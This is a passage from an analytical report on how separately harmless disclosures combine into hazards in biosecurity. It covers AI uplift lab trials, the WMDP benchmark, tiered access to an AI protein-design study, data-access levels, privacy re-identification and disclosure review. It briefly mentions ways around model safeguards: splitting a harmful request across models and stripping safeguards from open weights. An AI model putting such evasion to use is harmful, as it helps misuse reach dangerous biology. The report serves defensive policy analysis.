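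The main measure was whether a participant completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 participants with access to AI models did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%).

The trial was too small to show that the models were useless. Its planners expected success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without, so they recruited too few people to measure a much rarer outcome. If the models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

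Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in the trial. They estimated that a participant with an AI model was about 1.4 times as likely as one without to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it is weaker evidence than their planned comparison. The gain does not seem to multiply from one task to the next. If it did, three successive gains of 1.4 would make a participant 2.7 times as likely to complete the core sequence, but the estimate from the same statistical model was 1.32.

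The researchers suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Participants who used the models more did no better on the one task where the researchers could check this. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model.

Publishing the trial would also disclose information about AI and biology, so Hong and colleagues had a board of outside specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security assess the risks, and the board authorised publication. Two of the study's funders each had a representative on the board. One of those funders was the Frontier Model Forum, whose members make the models that the trial tested.

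The result is out of date as a guide to what the best models can do. Companies launched four new frontier models while the trial was running, according to a METR account by a member of the trial team. The newest model the participants used came out in August 2025, and nobody appears to have published a randomised laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models. The trial therefore cannot show that current models add little. Higher scores on question sets are not enough to show that they add a lot, because high scores in mid-2025 did not lead to success in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate the worst case.

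METR proposes running such trials about twice a year. This one took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, which is comparable to the cost of leading biology question sets. METR thinks finding good staff is a bigger obstacle than money.

METR reports that the result surprised most experts and experienced forecasters and led several people to lower their estimates of biological risk somewhat. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasts of biological risk moved closer together once participants had seen the result and each other's answers. The participants thought that if a repeat of the trial found fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. On that view, most of the gain in laboratory success would not lead to harm.

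In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued that models could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. They warned that assessments may give false security if they count on practical know-how as a barrier. Their evidence is examples of the guidance models give, which do not show what a user would manage to do with it. But the laboratory trial tested only novices, while Brent and McKelvey's argument also covers trained biologists, and nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with them. METR expects trials with teams of experts to be substantially harder to run, because experts are hard to recruit and success at new research is hard to define.

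### What the studies leave unmeasured

The studies can reach different results without contradicting one another, because they measure different things. In a planning exercise, expert judges score how convincing a document looks. In a test of question answering, the score depends on reaching a known answer, and the expert who wrote the question has already chosen the relevant facts and put them in the right technical terms. In a laboratory trial, participants have to do the work themselves and notice when it is going wrong.

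The mosaic effect depends on finding scattered documents, choosing the ones that matter and drawing a conclusion that appears in none of them. None of these tests measures that process on its own. In one of Zhang and colleagues' task sets, the researchers gave the novices the key published paper at the start. They thought this probably narrowed the gap between the groups, presumably because it left less for a model to help with.

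Livermore's Nth Country Experiment came closer, since its physicists had to find and connect the published work themselves, but it had no comparison group. In a modern version on a harmless subject, researchers could pick a conclusion that follows only from several papers taken together, mix those papers with hundreds of others, and measure how often people reach the conclusion with and without a model. Until someone runs such a test, the claim that language models are good at compiling scattered facts rests on inference from their other skills. The inference is plausible, because a model that answers difficult questions across many specialities must already be drawing on many sources.

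### What changes for a reviewer

Quist told classifiers to imagine a well-informed expert as the reader. Few real readers fit that description in 1991, but more do now if AI models are good at compiling scattered facts. A cautious reviewer might assume that some readers can give a capable model every public document on a subject.

In the invented figures used earlier to illustrate Bethe's view, a reader had a 0.5 chance of collecting the published sources and a 0.4 chance of deducing the conclusion from them, or 0.2 overall. If a model raised these probabilities to 0.9 and 0.8, which are also invented figures, the reader's overall chance would be 0.72.

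| | Without a model | With a model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of reaching the conclusion from published sources | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| Added by an article that states the conclusion | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Added by publishing the last missing fact | 0.20 | 0.72 |

The last row covers the case where one necessary fact is unpublished, so nobody can reach the conclusion until somebody publishes it. Publication raises the reader's chance of reaching the conclusion from 0 to 0.2 without a model and from 0 to 0.72 with one, an increase 3.6 times as large.

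If models are good at combining published facts, a reviewer should worry less about documents that only summarise those facts and more about small new details. Quist's advice to find the key piece and protect it becomes more important. There is less reason to withhold a summary, since a determined reader could use a model to produce one. A summary may also be the only version that a legislator or public health official has time to read.

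These figures assume that the model combines the facts correctly and that the reader can tell when it has. A novice who receives ten plausible combinations, nine of them wrong, may be no better off. An expert's article that states the conclusion may therefore add much more than 0.28 for readers who cannot check the combinations.

Reviewers cannot rely on AI companies to prevent this use of their models. Sandbrink pointed out that once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), others can remove its safeguards. Another known concern is that users may split a harmful request into harmless-looking parts, or spread it over several models "in a mosaic", as Zhang and colleagues put it.

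The public baseline also becomes harder to define. Hong and colleagues had to block AI summaries in search results to create an internet-only group, and Zhang and colleagues told their comparison group to avoid them. Outside a trial, most people searching the web neither block nor avoid these summaries. A reviewer assessing what readers could already find therefore has to decide whether to include what a model would infer from it. If so, the baseline rises whenever a better model comes out, even if nobody has published anything new about biology. An editor may have cleared a detail in 2015 because few readers would connect it with anything, but a model might connect it now. The editor cannot recall every copy of the paper, so reviewers of new details also have to consider the tools readers will have in later years.

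## Partial release of a question set, a protein-design study and biological data

The 2012 plan to publish the bird flu papers without their hazardous details failed partly because nobody could share the removed details with the scientists who needed them. Researchers have since tried to separate the hazardous parts from the publishable ones in a set of test questions and a protein-design study, and another group has proposed a way to do this for data on viruses. In each case, the researchers had to decide which parts were safe to publish, but they gave less attention to whether those parts would still be safe when combined.

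### Test questions close to hazardous knowledge

In March 2024 a consortium of academics and consultants released the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a benchmark, or fixed test for comparing models, made up of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) explained that AI developers kept their own tests of dangerous knowledge private, so outside researchers could not measure the risk or work on reducing it. The consortium also wanted a test for unlearning, the altering of a trained model so that it loses particular knowledge. The set described in the paper has 4,157 questions, 1,520 of them on biology, and cost more than $200,000 to write.

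Readers could learn dangerous knowledge from a public test of it, so the consortium wrote questions about material it considered a precursor, neighbour or component of that knowledge. A model that knows this material probably also knows some of the dangerous material, so its score could be used to estimate how it would do on questions too dangerous to publish.

The consortium then immediately removed any question that an expert flagged as sensitive "based on their own risk models". Most concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two more experts checked each question in those subjects. Outside lawyers assessed the publication against US export-control rules. The consortium removed 122 biology questions in this process and kept them as a private set.

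The experts judged each question on its own. The lawyers considered the publication as a whole, but they were checking for legal restrictions, not for what a reader could assemble from it. The paper does not describe anyone reading the 1,520 biology questions as a set. Spending a minute on each possible pair would take one person nearly ten working years, which may be a good enough reason not to do it.

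The consortium made one decision about whole subjects rather than single questions. It consulted outside biosecurity experts about which subjects to cover and accepted that it could not list every relevant subject in public. Leaving out a whole subject protects better against combination than deleting single questions, because the remaining questions are less likely to fill the gap. But Li and colleagues present the decision as a judgement about each subject's risk and do not discuss what the published subjects reveal about the missing ones.

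Li and colleagues chose to include components, which makes the omission more awkward, since a component is by definition part of something worse. They argued that a model with a high score is not necessarily unsafe, because it may lack the reasoning to combine what it knows. That was a fair point about the models of early 2024, but in making it they conceded that the danger lies partly in combining the pieces, which a filter that checks questions one at a time cannot detect.

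The strongest defence of the release is that the questions are short and many came from open-access papers. An expert's selection can still be informative, as Quist argued, but a list of exam questions conveys much less than a review article. The consortium judged that the published subjects were unlikely to add significant risk. That seems plausible, although it experimented only on models and did not test what a person could learn from the set.

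The consortium tested two openly available models on the 122 withheld questions, before and after unlearning, and both scored about as well on them as on the public ones. Li and colleagues took this as evidence that the public set is a reasonable proxy. It is some evidence, but similar scores could mean only that the two sets were about equally difficult. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right because they cannot see the private questions.

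Researchers can use the benchmark to measure what a model knows or to test unlearning methods, and Li and colleagues suggested that a high score could trigger a fuller evaluation. It is probably less useful now for comparing the best models. GPT-4 already answered 81.6% of the biology questions correctly when the benchmark came out, and models have improved greatly at biology since then. A harder test such as the Virology Capabilities Test can distinguish them better.

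Li and colleagues also made several criticisms that still apply. Models may have memorised answers from papers in their training data. Multiple-choice questions do not show whether a model would give useful help in an actual attempt, and a fixed set cannot keep up with new threats. A low score after unlearning could therefore create false confidence. The unlearning method also removed ordinary knowledge. One model's accuracy on a general virology test fell from 56.6% to 27.7%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Whatever protection the method gave, it left the model much less useful to virology students.

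### A protein-design study with three tiers of access

On 2 October 2025 *Science* published a study by researchers at Microsoft, the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience and other organisations. They tested whether the software that DNA manufacturers use to screen orders would recognise harmful proteins redesigned with AI. The software often missed them, and the manufacturers received improved software before the study came out.

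Fixing the software took much less time than deciding what to publish. Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft said on a Microsoft Research podcast that the main screening systems had their first fix within a week or two and that the team wrote its first paper within a month. The team then spent between a year and a half and nearly two years working out what the paper should contain. *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025), an article in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, reports that Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, took the first paper to a workshop in October 2023, where a US National Security Council official told him that he probably shouldn't distribute it.

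At the National Academies workshop in 2025, James Diggans, who set up Twist's biosecurity programme, described how an early report was reviewed. The reviewers disagreed widely, and each one's opinion matched their tolerance for risk. He said the least tolerant could have outsized influence because information was removed until every reviewer was satisfied. He seems to have meant the review of the December 2024 preprint, not the later one at *Science*.

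A little arithmetic shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that ten reviewers each have a 10% chance of objecting to any given detail, independently of one another, and that one objection is enough to remove it. A detail then survives with probability

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

A paper with 20 such details would keep about seven. If removing a detail required a majority of the reviewers, the paper would almost certainly keep all 20. The figures are invented, but the same experts with the same opinions produce very different papers under the two rules. Adding reviewers under the first rule removes still more details, even if the paper is no more dangerous.

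The most cautious reviewer may still be right. A detail may look harmless to nine people but dangerous to a tenth, who knows an unpublished fact that makes it dangerous in combination. A majority vote would overrule the only person who had noticed the risk. Diggans wanted a shared vocabulary for information hazards and a structured way for people to defend their judgements, which would help distinguish reviewers who know something from those who are merely nervous. Some disagreement would remain because, as he pointed out, nobody can make the designs and test whether they would work as weapons, so reviewers cannot check whether they were right.

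Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale, a company that makes AI models of proteins, told the same workshop that his outside reviewers had agreed fairly easily. He thought this might be because the company had asked them to concentrate on concrete, immediate risks instead of hypothetical ones. Narrow instructions probably do help reviewers agree, but they may also discourage them from raising a combination that depends on something nobody has published yet. Some of the agreement may therefore come from the instructions instead of the evidence.

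Horvitz said on the podcast that reviewers at *Science* asked for some of the sensitive details that the team had withheld. The Tech reports that the journal rejected the first submission because its description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the work. By either account, one group of experts wanted information that another had pushed to keep out of the paper, and both were doing their jobs properly.

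The withheld material is available through managed access, and the non-profit International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) handles requests for it. Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS told Microsoft Research that the team had asked what someone might do with each kind of data and whether publishing it would change the risk, given what people could already do with public tools. By that test, much of what the preprint had left out could go into the *Science* paper. The rest was divided into three tiers: the redesigned protein sequences, the same sequences together with the screening results, and the software.

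This attempt came closest of the three to judging the released parts together. The second tier exists because a record linking designs to results, an association in Quist's sense, is more sensitive than the designs alone. The team also compared each addition of its own material with the public baseline, but Alexanian did not describe any check of how the published paper might combine with other groups' later work.

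Applicants need a reason for wanting the data and either a recognisable institution or a good explanation for not having one. Alexanian said most requests should succeed. IBBIS gives anyone it refuses its reasons and lets them respond. Government agencies and biosecurity experts advised on the arrangement, but the researchers and the journal decided to hold material back, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. *Science* had not used tiered access before. Horvitz endowed the scheme so that it could continue indefinitely.

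This may have been possible in 2025, when it had not been in 2012, partly because a private organisation holds the material and is not subject to freedom-of-information requests as a US agency would be. The task was also easier because health agencies did not urgently need the withheld data to watch for an outbreak, as they had with bird flu. Applicants in other countries may still raise the export-control questions that complicated the earlier plan.

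The arrangement cannot stop approved recipients from pooling their data or passing it on, but IBBIS can see who has asked for what. Alexanian said that IBBIS was already talking to other researchers about similar schemes. An organisation that held several teams' withheld data could compare them before releasing any, much as Ehrlich had hoped a national commission would. Diggans wants the study repeated every six months, which would give such an organisation more to compare, but each repeat would also give readers a new set of results for differencing.

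Some research would never reach such an organisation. Anthony Gitter of the University of Wisconsin–Madison told the National Academies workshop that many people who build AI tools for biology do not care about journals and post their work online. *Science* could insist on an arrangement because the authors wanted it to publish their work.

### Five levels of access for data on viruses

In February 2026, a group of researchers proposed controls that would start before a study reaches a journal, when scientists produce the data that AI models learn from. They published the proposal in *Science* and a version of it in a companion paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026). In the companion paper, they argue that a biological model's capabilities depend closely on its training data, so controlling a small amount of data could prevent a dangerous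 capability from spreading.

According to Bloomfield and colleagues, an international group of more than 100 researchers endorsed the general idea of data controls at a conference marking 50 years since the 1975 Asilomar meeting, where scientists had discussed the risks of genetic engineering. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* reports that the group endorsed the framework itself. The companion paper is more reliable on this point because its authors wrote the framework, and they present the five levels as their own preliminary suggestion.

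They call these Biosecurity Data Levels. The name imitates the safety levels of biological laboratories, but the two scales do not correspond.

| Level | What a model might learn from the data | Main condition for access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything outside the other levels, which covers most biological data | None |
| 1 | General patterns across a very broad group of viruses | Managed access, with a record of who used what |
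| 2 | Certain traits of viruses from families that could cause pandemics in animals | Confirmed identity |
| 3 | Certain traits of viruses from families likely to infect people | Approval of the intended use |
| 4 | Ways in which altered viruses from families likely to cause human pandemics are worse than natural ones | Screening in advance |

At levels 3 and 4, the top two, approved scientists would work in a trusted research environment. They would bring their software to a secure computer that holds the data, and staff would check any results before the results left the system. The scientists could then learn from the data without ever having a copy. Researchers already use such systems for medical records.

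The levels would apply only to new data. Congress would create an independent board to write the rules, which would cover private companies as well as scientists with government grants. The lead scientist on a project would choose a level before collecting any data, and a committee would review the choice by a fixed deadline. Scientists could appeal to an independent body. The board would lift the restrictions on data about a virus that was causing a serious outbreak.

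### Datasets that become sensitive when merged

Bloomfield and colleagues give no rule for merged datasets. A scientist would classify a project by what its own data might teach a model, before seeing its results or anyone else's. The closest safeguard is software that monitors how people use restricted data and flags suspicious behaviour, including unusual combinations of datasets. This monitoring would be required from level 1 upwards but optional at level 0, so someone could merge two level 0 datasets without being flagged.

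For example, one laboratory might publish the genes of 500 tomato plants, each with a code number, and another might publish the fruit size of the same plants under the same codes. Neither table alone would show which genes go with large fruit, but anyone could find out by joining them. If that link were sensitive, a reviewer who saw one table at a time would approve both.

The framework avoids some of this problem. For the viruses of greatest concern, it restricts certain measurements as well as the data linking them to genes, so fewer of the pieces would be public. The problem is greater for limits based on quantity. Bloomfield and colleagues want the board's rules to take account of how much data a project collects. If the threshold were 10,000 records (an invented figure), three laboratories could publish 4,000 each without restriction, and a developer could train a model on all 12,000.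 The Atomic Energy Commission could hide the total in its shipping records because it owned them all, but no single laboratory would own all of this data.

Training a model is itself a way of merging data. The proposal assumes that a model learns abilities closely related to the data it has seen, so that withholding the most relevant data withholds the ability. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that the framework would need revision if models can generalise well enough from large amounts of more ordinary data. That would be the most troublesome form of the mosaic effect, because there would be no particular dataset to protect. They call for experiments that add and remove particular datasets and measure what changes. This is the right way to test the assumption, but the results would need careful handling because they would also identify the most useful data.

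### Objections and adoption

The proposal would keep most data open, as advocates of open science want. It places no restrictions on Level 0 data and says governments should be wary of creating barriers. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, who co-wrote it, told Axios that legitimate researchers should have access, but that nobody should post the riskiest data where people can download it anonymously. She said some developers already leave virus data out of their training sets, but have to guess what to exclude because they have no expert guidance.

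Sofroniew said at the workshop that excluding virus data from one of his company's models had made it less valuable to people who study viruses or develop vaccines. Access controls might serve these scientists better than exclusion if approval is quick, but it often isn't. Bloomfield and colleagues describe how committees at the National Institutes of Health can take months over requests for human genetic data, and how scientists complain that some refusals seem arbitrary. Their deadlines and appeals are meant to address these problems, but a deadline helps only if the committee has enough staff to meet it.

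Gitter argued for "open science by default" at the 2025 workshop, before the *Science* article appeared. He accepted controlled access for very specific needs, and suggested that people should consider the worst risks earlier and sometimes not do the research at all. In his view, a dataset too dangerous to publish raises the question of why anybody should create it. Scientists preparing for a pandemic would often have a reason to create one.

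Outbreaks are a harder problem. A University of Virginia academic, writing in *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), welcomed the proposal but noted that tiered access conflicts with the pressure to share data quickly during an outbreak. A second post, *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), also addresses this conflict. The exemption for outbreaks resolves part of it, but somebody must first decide that an outbreak is serious enough, and in the first days of a new disease scientists may need the data to establish that. The exemption would also have to cover older restricted data on related viruses, which could be as useful as data on the new one.

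The same academic raised another objection, this time to a separate plan by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, for managing access to biological AI tools. Universities promote scientists for publishing openly, and promotion committees had only recently learned to value open software, so they would probably give less credit for a tool released under restrictions. Somebody would also have to pay to maintain the access system. Both problems apply to restricted data as well. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for a shared secure platform, which would help with funding but not with promotions.

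The framework was still a proposal some weeks after publication, when two of its authors discussed it on a podcast accompanying *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity* (Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield, 2026). They did not want to wait for Congress, and their paper suggests that agencies such as the National Institutes of Health write a first version of the rules for research they fund. According to Mondaq's summary, the July 2026 US policy on dangerous experiments governs which research gets federal money and does not create levels of access to data.

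Other plans for biological data could make it easier to merge datasets. In May 2026, *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (Judd, 2026) proposed a managed-access framework for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium. Judd complained that American biological data sits in separate, incompatible systems, which holds back science and weakens national security. The White House's Genesis Mission also aims to train AI on very large scientific datasets. Researchers have good reasons to want their data in compatible formats, and according to the paper that set out the five levels, common standards should help legitimate users. But compatible formats also remove much of the work of joining datasets, including those that a scientist classified as level 0 because they were harmless alone.

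## How a reviewer can test several disclosures together

Nobody can yet say how often merging two harmless datasets about viruses would reveal something sensitive. For datasets about people, researchers have measured it.

### What three ordinary facts reveal

Medical records without names may still include each patient's ZIP code, sex and date of birth. Voter lists include the same three facts along with names. Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, explained how someone with both could match a diagnosis to a name. One voter list had 54,805 voters in five ZIP codes. Five ZIP codes, two sexes and a hundred years of birth dates make 365,000 combinations, so most combinations matched nobody and many matched only one voter. According to AboutMyInfo's *How unique am I?*, her earliest example was the medical information of William Weld, a former governor of Massachusetts.

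Sweeney estimated from the 1990 census that the three facts probably singled out 87% of Americans, or 216 million of 248 million. Her estimate fell to 53% with a town instead of a ZIP code and to 18% with a county, according to Data Privacy Lab's *Identifiability Project*. Golle later used the 2000 census and estimated a lower share for ZIP codes, 63%, in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*.

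Estimates like these depend heavily on how many people share a ZIP code. Suppose one has 25,000 residents, half of them women, with ages spread evenly over 80 years. About 156 of the women were then born in any given year. The chance that none of the other 155 shares a particular woman's birthday is

(364/365)¹⁵⁵ ≈ 0.65.

With 100,000 residents, the chance falls to 0.18. Anyone who doubts the result can change the assumptions and recalculate, so a disagreement between 87% and 63% is a fairly minor problem.

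Sweeney's team also tested the method on volunteers in the Personal Genome Project, which publishes their genetic and health information. According to *Reidentifying Anonymous Data*, a 2013 blog post by the security writer Bruce Schneier, the team looked at 1,130 volunteers, of whom about 579 had given all three facts. It named 241 of that smaller group, or 42%. The project then checked the names against its own records and confirmed 97% of them, allowing for nicknames.

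In May 2013 the White House budget office used the intelligence agencies' term "mosaic effect" in its open-data policy, M-13-13. The office told federal agencies to consider, before releasing data, whether someone could combine the data with other public information from any source to identify a person or create another security problem. It also recognised that the answer could change as new data and better technology appeared.

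### Losses that add up

Sweeney's method shows what a release has already revealed. Computer scientists later developed differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits in advance what a release can reveal. A release meets this guarantee with loss ε if changing one person's record changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε, so a smaller ε means better protection.

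Suppose a survey asks whether people have ever cheated on their taxes. Each person secretly rolls dice and gives the true answer with probability 3/4 and the opposite answer with probability 1/4. A "yes" is then three times as likely from a cheat as from an honest taxpayer, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. If the survey asks again and each person rolls again, two yeses are nine times as likely from a cheat. The factors multiply, so the losses add:

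e^ε₁ × e^ε₂ = e^(ε₁ + ε₂).

The composition rule adds up the privacy loss from separate answers. Suppose 1% of people cheat. The chance that a particular person cheats rises to about 3% after one yes, 8% after two and 71% after five. No single answer reveals much, but the total loss is known in advance. A statistics office can therefore set a limit for the whole year and divide it among its planned releases.

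The composition rule avoids the flaw in Quist's sum of zeros because each loss is calculated for the worst case, whatever else the reader knows, as long as the random choices stay secret. But the rule works only if every release contains fresh random error.

### Why a name is easier to check than a hazard

The Personal Genome Project knew which volunteer each profile belonged to, so Sweeney's team could count how many of its hundreds of guesses were right. A reviewer who suspects that two virology papers are dangerous together has no similar record to check against, and no one may test the suspicion by building a weapon. Disagreements like the one over the protein-design study are therefore hard to settle.

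Adding random error also works less well for these disclosures than for personal data. A health department can add small errors to its patient counts and still publish useful totals, but a biologist who added them to a description of a virus would be publishing false results. An AI company could add small errors to its test scores, though this would make models somewhat harder to compare. The privacy guarantee also has to protect a defined unit, such as one person's record, and a dangerous idea has no obvious equivalent.

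As in the privacy tests, a reviewer can still check readers' guesses against a known answer. If a publisher has decided to withhold a particular fact, the publisher knows what that fact is. The reviewer cannot measure how dangerous a set of disclosures is, but can test whether readers can work out the withheld fact from it.

### Counting what a threat claim gives away

Suppose a publisher sorts threat claims using four types of actor (A1 to A4), six categories of agent (B1 to B6), five stages (C1 to C5) and four bands of scale (D1 to D4). These are labels only and stand for nothing in particular. There are

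4 × 6 × 5 × 4 = 480

possible combinations. A claim that fixes all four fields leaves one.

Information theory measures this narrowing in bits, where each bit halves the number of possibilities. Cook applies the measure to privacy in *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate*, counting 29.7 bits in a ZIP code, sex and birth date, more than the 28 to 29 needed to pick out one American. Going from 480 combinations to one takes log₂(480), or 8.9 bits. The agent category and the stage, which concern means, account for 4.9 of these bits, and the actor and scale account for the other 4.

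Now suppose the publisher's first report, in March, specifies the actor, the agent category and the scale but not the stage. It says that the tests raised concern at one of the five stages and that the company will not repeat that stage's test because it considers the result settled. A second report, in September, covers a newer model. It lists the stages the company tested again, C1, C2, C3 and C5, and mentions no concern.

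| What the reader has | Combinations left | Bits in total |
|---|---|---|
| Neither report | 480 | 0 |
| The actor and scale from the first report | 30 | 4.0 |
| The whole first report | 5 | 6.6 |
| Both reports | 1 | 8.9 |

The missing stage is C4, which the first report never names. Someone who reads only the second report has no reason to think that C4's absence means anything. The second report therefore gives 2.3 bits of information about the stage of concern, but only to a reader who has read the first.

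The bits therefore add up exactly only if the reviewer measures each report against everything that came before it. Here, 6.6 and 2.3 bits make 8.9. If the reviewer scores each report alone, the figure for the stage is 0 both times and the total is too low.

The reviewer also has to account for what the public already knows. If a newspaper had reported in June that the concern was at C4, the September report would add nothing. A rumour would only reduce what the report adds. A reader who was 60% sure of C4 gains about 0.7 bits from confirmation, and one who was 90% sure gains about 0.15. The reviewer can therefore measure the value of official confirmation, which agencies defending mosaic claims in court usually left vague.

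A reader can also learn something about a field that the claim leaves blank. Suppose it is common knowledge that an actor of type A2 could cause harm on scale D3 in only six of the 30 ways that the agent categories and stages allow. A claim that gives only the actor and the scale then rules out 24 of the 30, which gives the reader 2.3 bits of information about the means. A publisher who thinks the actor and scale are always safe to state should do this calculation first.

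Bits measure how much a disclosure narrows the possibilities, not how much harm it could do. Learning that the scale is D1, the smallest, gives a reader the same two bits as learning that it is D4. Ruling out five agent categories may help an attacker a great deal or tell him only what he had assumed. The count also depends on how finely the publisher divides the subject. With 60 agent categories instead of six, naming one would convey 5.9 bits instead of 2.6. A reviewer can use the figures to compare two drafts on the same grid and to notice that a field everyone thought was blank has been filled in, but not to show that a claim is safe to publish.

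### What existing checklists ask

In October 2025 RAND's Meselson Center, which studies biological threats, published a procedure for deciding what to disclose from its own research. Atanda and colleagues describe it as a living framework, and it had not been peer reviewed. They based its questions on a literature search and RAND experts' advice, then tried them out in a tabletop exercise and on real projects.

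The lead researcher answers 26 questions in two parts. The first part has ten questions, takes under half an hour and accompanies the project proposal. It asks whether the work is likely to discover a new type of information hazard, create a new instance of a known one or amplify an existing one. It also asks who might exploit the information, how severe the harm could be, and what benefits the world would lose if the researchers held back. The second part has 16 questions and takes about an hour. The lead researcher completes it within eight weeks of starting the project and no later than its midpoint, when the likely findings should be clearer. Both parts are repeated at the end of the project, before publication.

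Some answers are scores from 1 to 5 for how likely misuse is and how bad it would be. The centre's leaders place the scores on a five-by-five grid with four risk groups. Low-risk work goes ahead without restriction. For intermediate risk, the recommendation is to publish without the hazardous parts, such as methods or sensitive data. For high risk, researchers share results only with people who need them, and for critical risk they do not do the work. For example, a project that scores 3 for likelihood and 2 for consequences is in the intermediate group.

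Atanda and colleagues warn that such grids handle rare disasters badly. Events with probabilities of 0.01% and 1% can receive the same score, although the second is 100 times as likely. They recommend direct calculation for very unlikely but very severe cases, which may include most of those that worry biosecurity experts.

Their paper puts the complete forms in separate files, but none of the questions it describes covers what a project's findings would reveal in combination with other publications. The closest questions are about whether the project amplifies existing hazards and how novel and accessible its information is. A researcher could answer all of these truthfully about a report like the September one above, which contains nothing new except a list of tests. The final assessment comes at the right time, just before publication, but it is mainly meant to compare the researchers'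 answers with their earlier ones and to catch unexpected hazards from the project itself.

NSABB's *Responsible Communication of Life Sciences Research with Dual Use Potential*, an older checklist taken from the board's 2007 proposals, tells people assessing a research project to consider whether the information would have to be combined with other information to pose a threat, and to ask "is that other information already available?" The board included these questions in deciding whether somebody could "directly" misuse the findings, so it evidently understood "directly" more broadly than most readers would.

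The question comes from the board's list for assessing research. The board's separate list for deciding what to publish covers how novel the information is and whether anyone could misapply it directly, but does not mention combinations. The board also meant the publication list only for work that someone had already identified as of concern, so reviewers would not apply it to a paper that looked harmless.

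Threat claims about AI usually rest on computer-based tests, and guidance on those is still incomplete. Research funders using the Nuclear Threat Initiative's (NTI) *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity and Biosafety Risks* (2026) first check whether a project is done entirely on computers. If it is, they have to rely on other guidelines for now, because NTI has not finished its own for such projects.

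### A search of 52,713 preprints

Reviewers need a way to find papers worth combining before they can look for dangerous combinations in the published literature. In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried to find such papers on bioRxiv, a website where biologists post papers before peer review. In May 2026 they reported on 52,713 papers from 2024 and 2025, using only titles and abstracts.

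Sharma and colleagues first searched for keywords from official lists of controlled agents and from oversight policies, which left 2,361 papers, or 4.5% of the papers searched. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then scored the 1,000 most recent of these from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. Nine criteria concerned dual-use research, three concerned pathogens that might cause pandemics, and the researchers devised the other five to pick up sensitive technical detail. The model scored each paper three times, with the criteria in a different order each time, and the researchers flagged any paper that averaged at least 3 on any criterion.

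The researchers flagged 232 of the 1,000 papers the model scored (23.2%). Of these, 114 met the threshold on a dual-use criterion, 142 on a pandemic criterion and 53 on one of the researchers' own criteria. Thirteen met it on at least one criterion of each kind. If the rate were the same among the unscored papers that passed the keyword search, about 550 papers would qualify, roughly 1% of the whole collection. That is only a guess, because the 1,000 papers were the newest, not a random sample.

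The scores are not very reliable. OpenAI's openly available gpt-oss-120b gave the same 1,000 papers an average score of 0.19, while GPT-4.1 gave them 1.16. Sharma and colleagues also measured how consistent GPT-4.1's scores were across the three runs, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Only eight of the 17 criteria reached 0.67, the usual minimum for tentative conclusions, and none reached the 0.80 normally expected for reliable ones. The paper also uses different names for some criteria in different places, which makes it hard to match a consistency figure to a definition. No panel of experts checked the flags on a large scale.

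Two control groups give the method more support. The researchers tested the models on 500 biology papers that did not match the keyword search and 500 random papers from a server that mostly covers other subjects. The average scores were 0.020 and 0.001, so the models were at least not rating every paper as dangerous. But this test is much easier than separating worrying papers from merely relevant ones.

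Sharma and colleagues say that their results show what information is available, not what anyone could do with it. For the mosaic effect, the more serious limit is that the model read each paper alone. Each of the 13 papers that met all three thresholds combines several worrying features in a single abstract, but the study does not show whether any two papers would be more worrying together. The 232 flagged papers make 26,796 pairs. At a minute a pair, one person could look at them all in about 11 working weeks, but could not do the same for the full collection, which makes about 1.4 billion pairs.

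A list of flagged papers could itself be sensitive, so whoever runs such a search has to decide who may see the result.

### A review in five steps

None of these methods is enough on its own to show a publisher what readers could learn by combining its next report with its earlier ones. But a company, journal or institute could combine parts of them into a sequence of steps.

The reviewer writes down a public baseline of what readers can already find on a stated date, including what they could learn by giving public documents to a widely available AI model. This prevents later disputes about what was already public. The baseline goes out of date, so if the review takes several months, the reviewer should check it again at the end.

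The reviewer should list the publisher's earlier disclosures, which for an AI company include system cards, risk reports, policies, corrections, blog posts, evidence to legislators and interviews with staff. The list should also record omissions that a reader could notice, such as a test that appeared in one report but not the next. In the invented example, readers could identify the stage because the September report left it out.

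The reviewer tests statements in pairs, asking what each statement in the draft would add for someone who already has each earlier one. A grid like the one above records which possibilities remain. If a draft contains 40 statements and the company has published 200, there are 8,000 pairs of old and new statements and another 780 pairs within the draft. Many pairs will obviously be unrelated. An AI model could sort them first, provided it runs where nobody outside can see the draft.

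Checking pairs does not catch everything. Someone can split a secret into three numbers so that any two reveal nothing, and information can end up split across three facts in the same way by accident. The same 240 statements make nearly a million trios that include something from the draft, which is too many for any reviewer to read, so the next step works backward.

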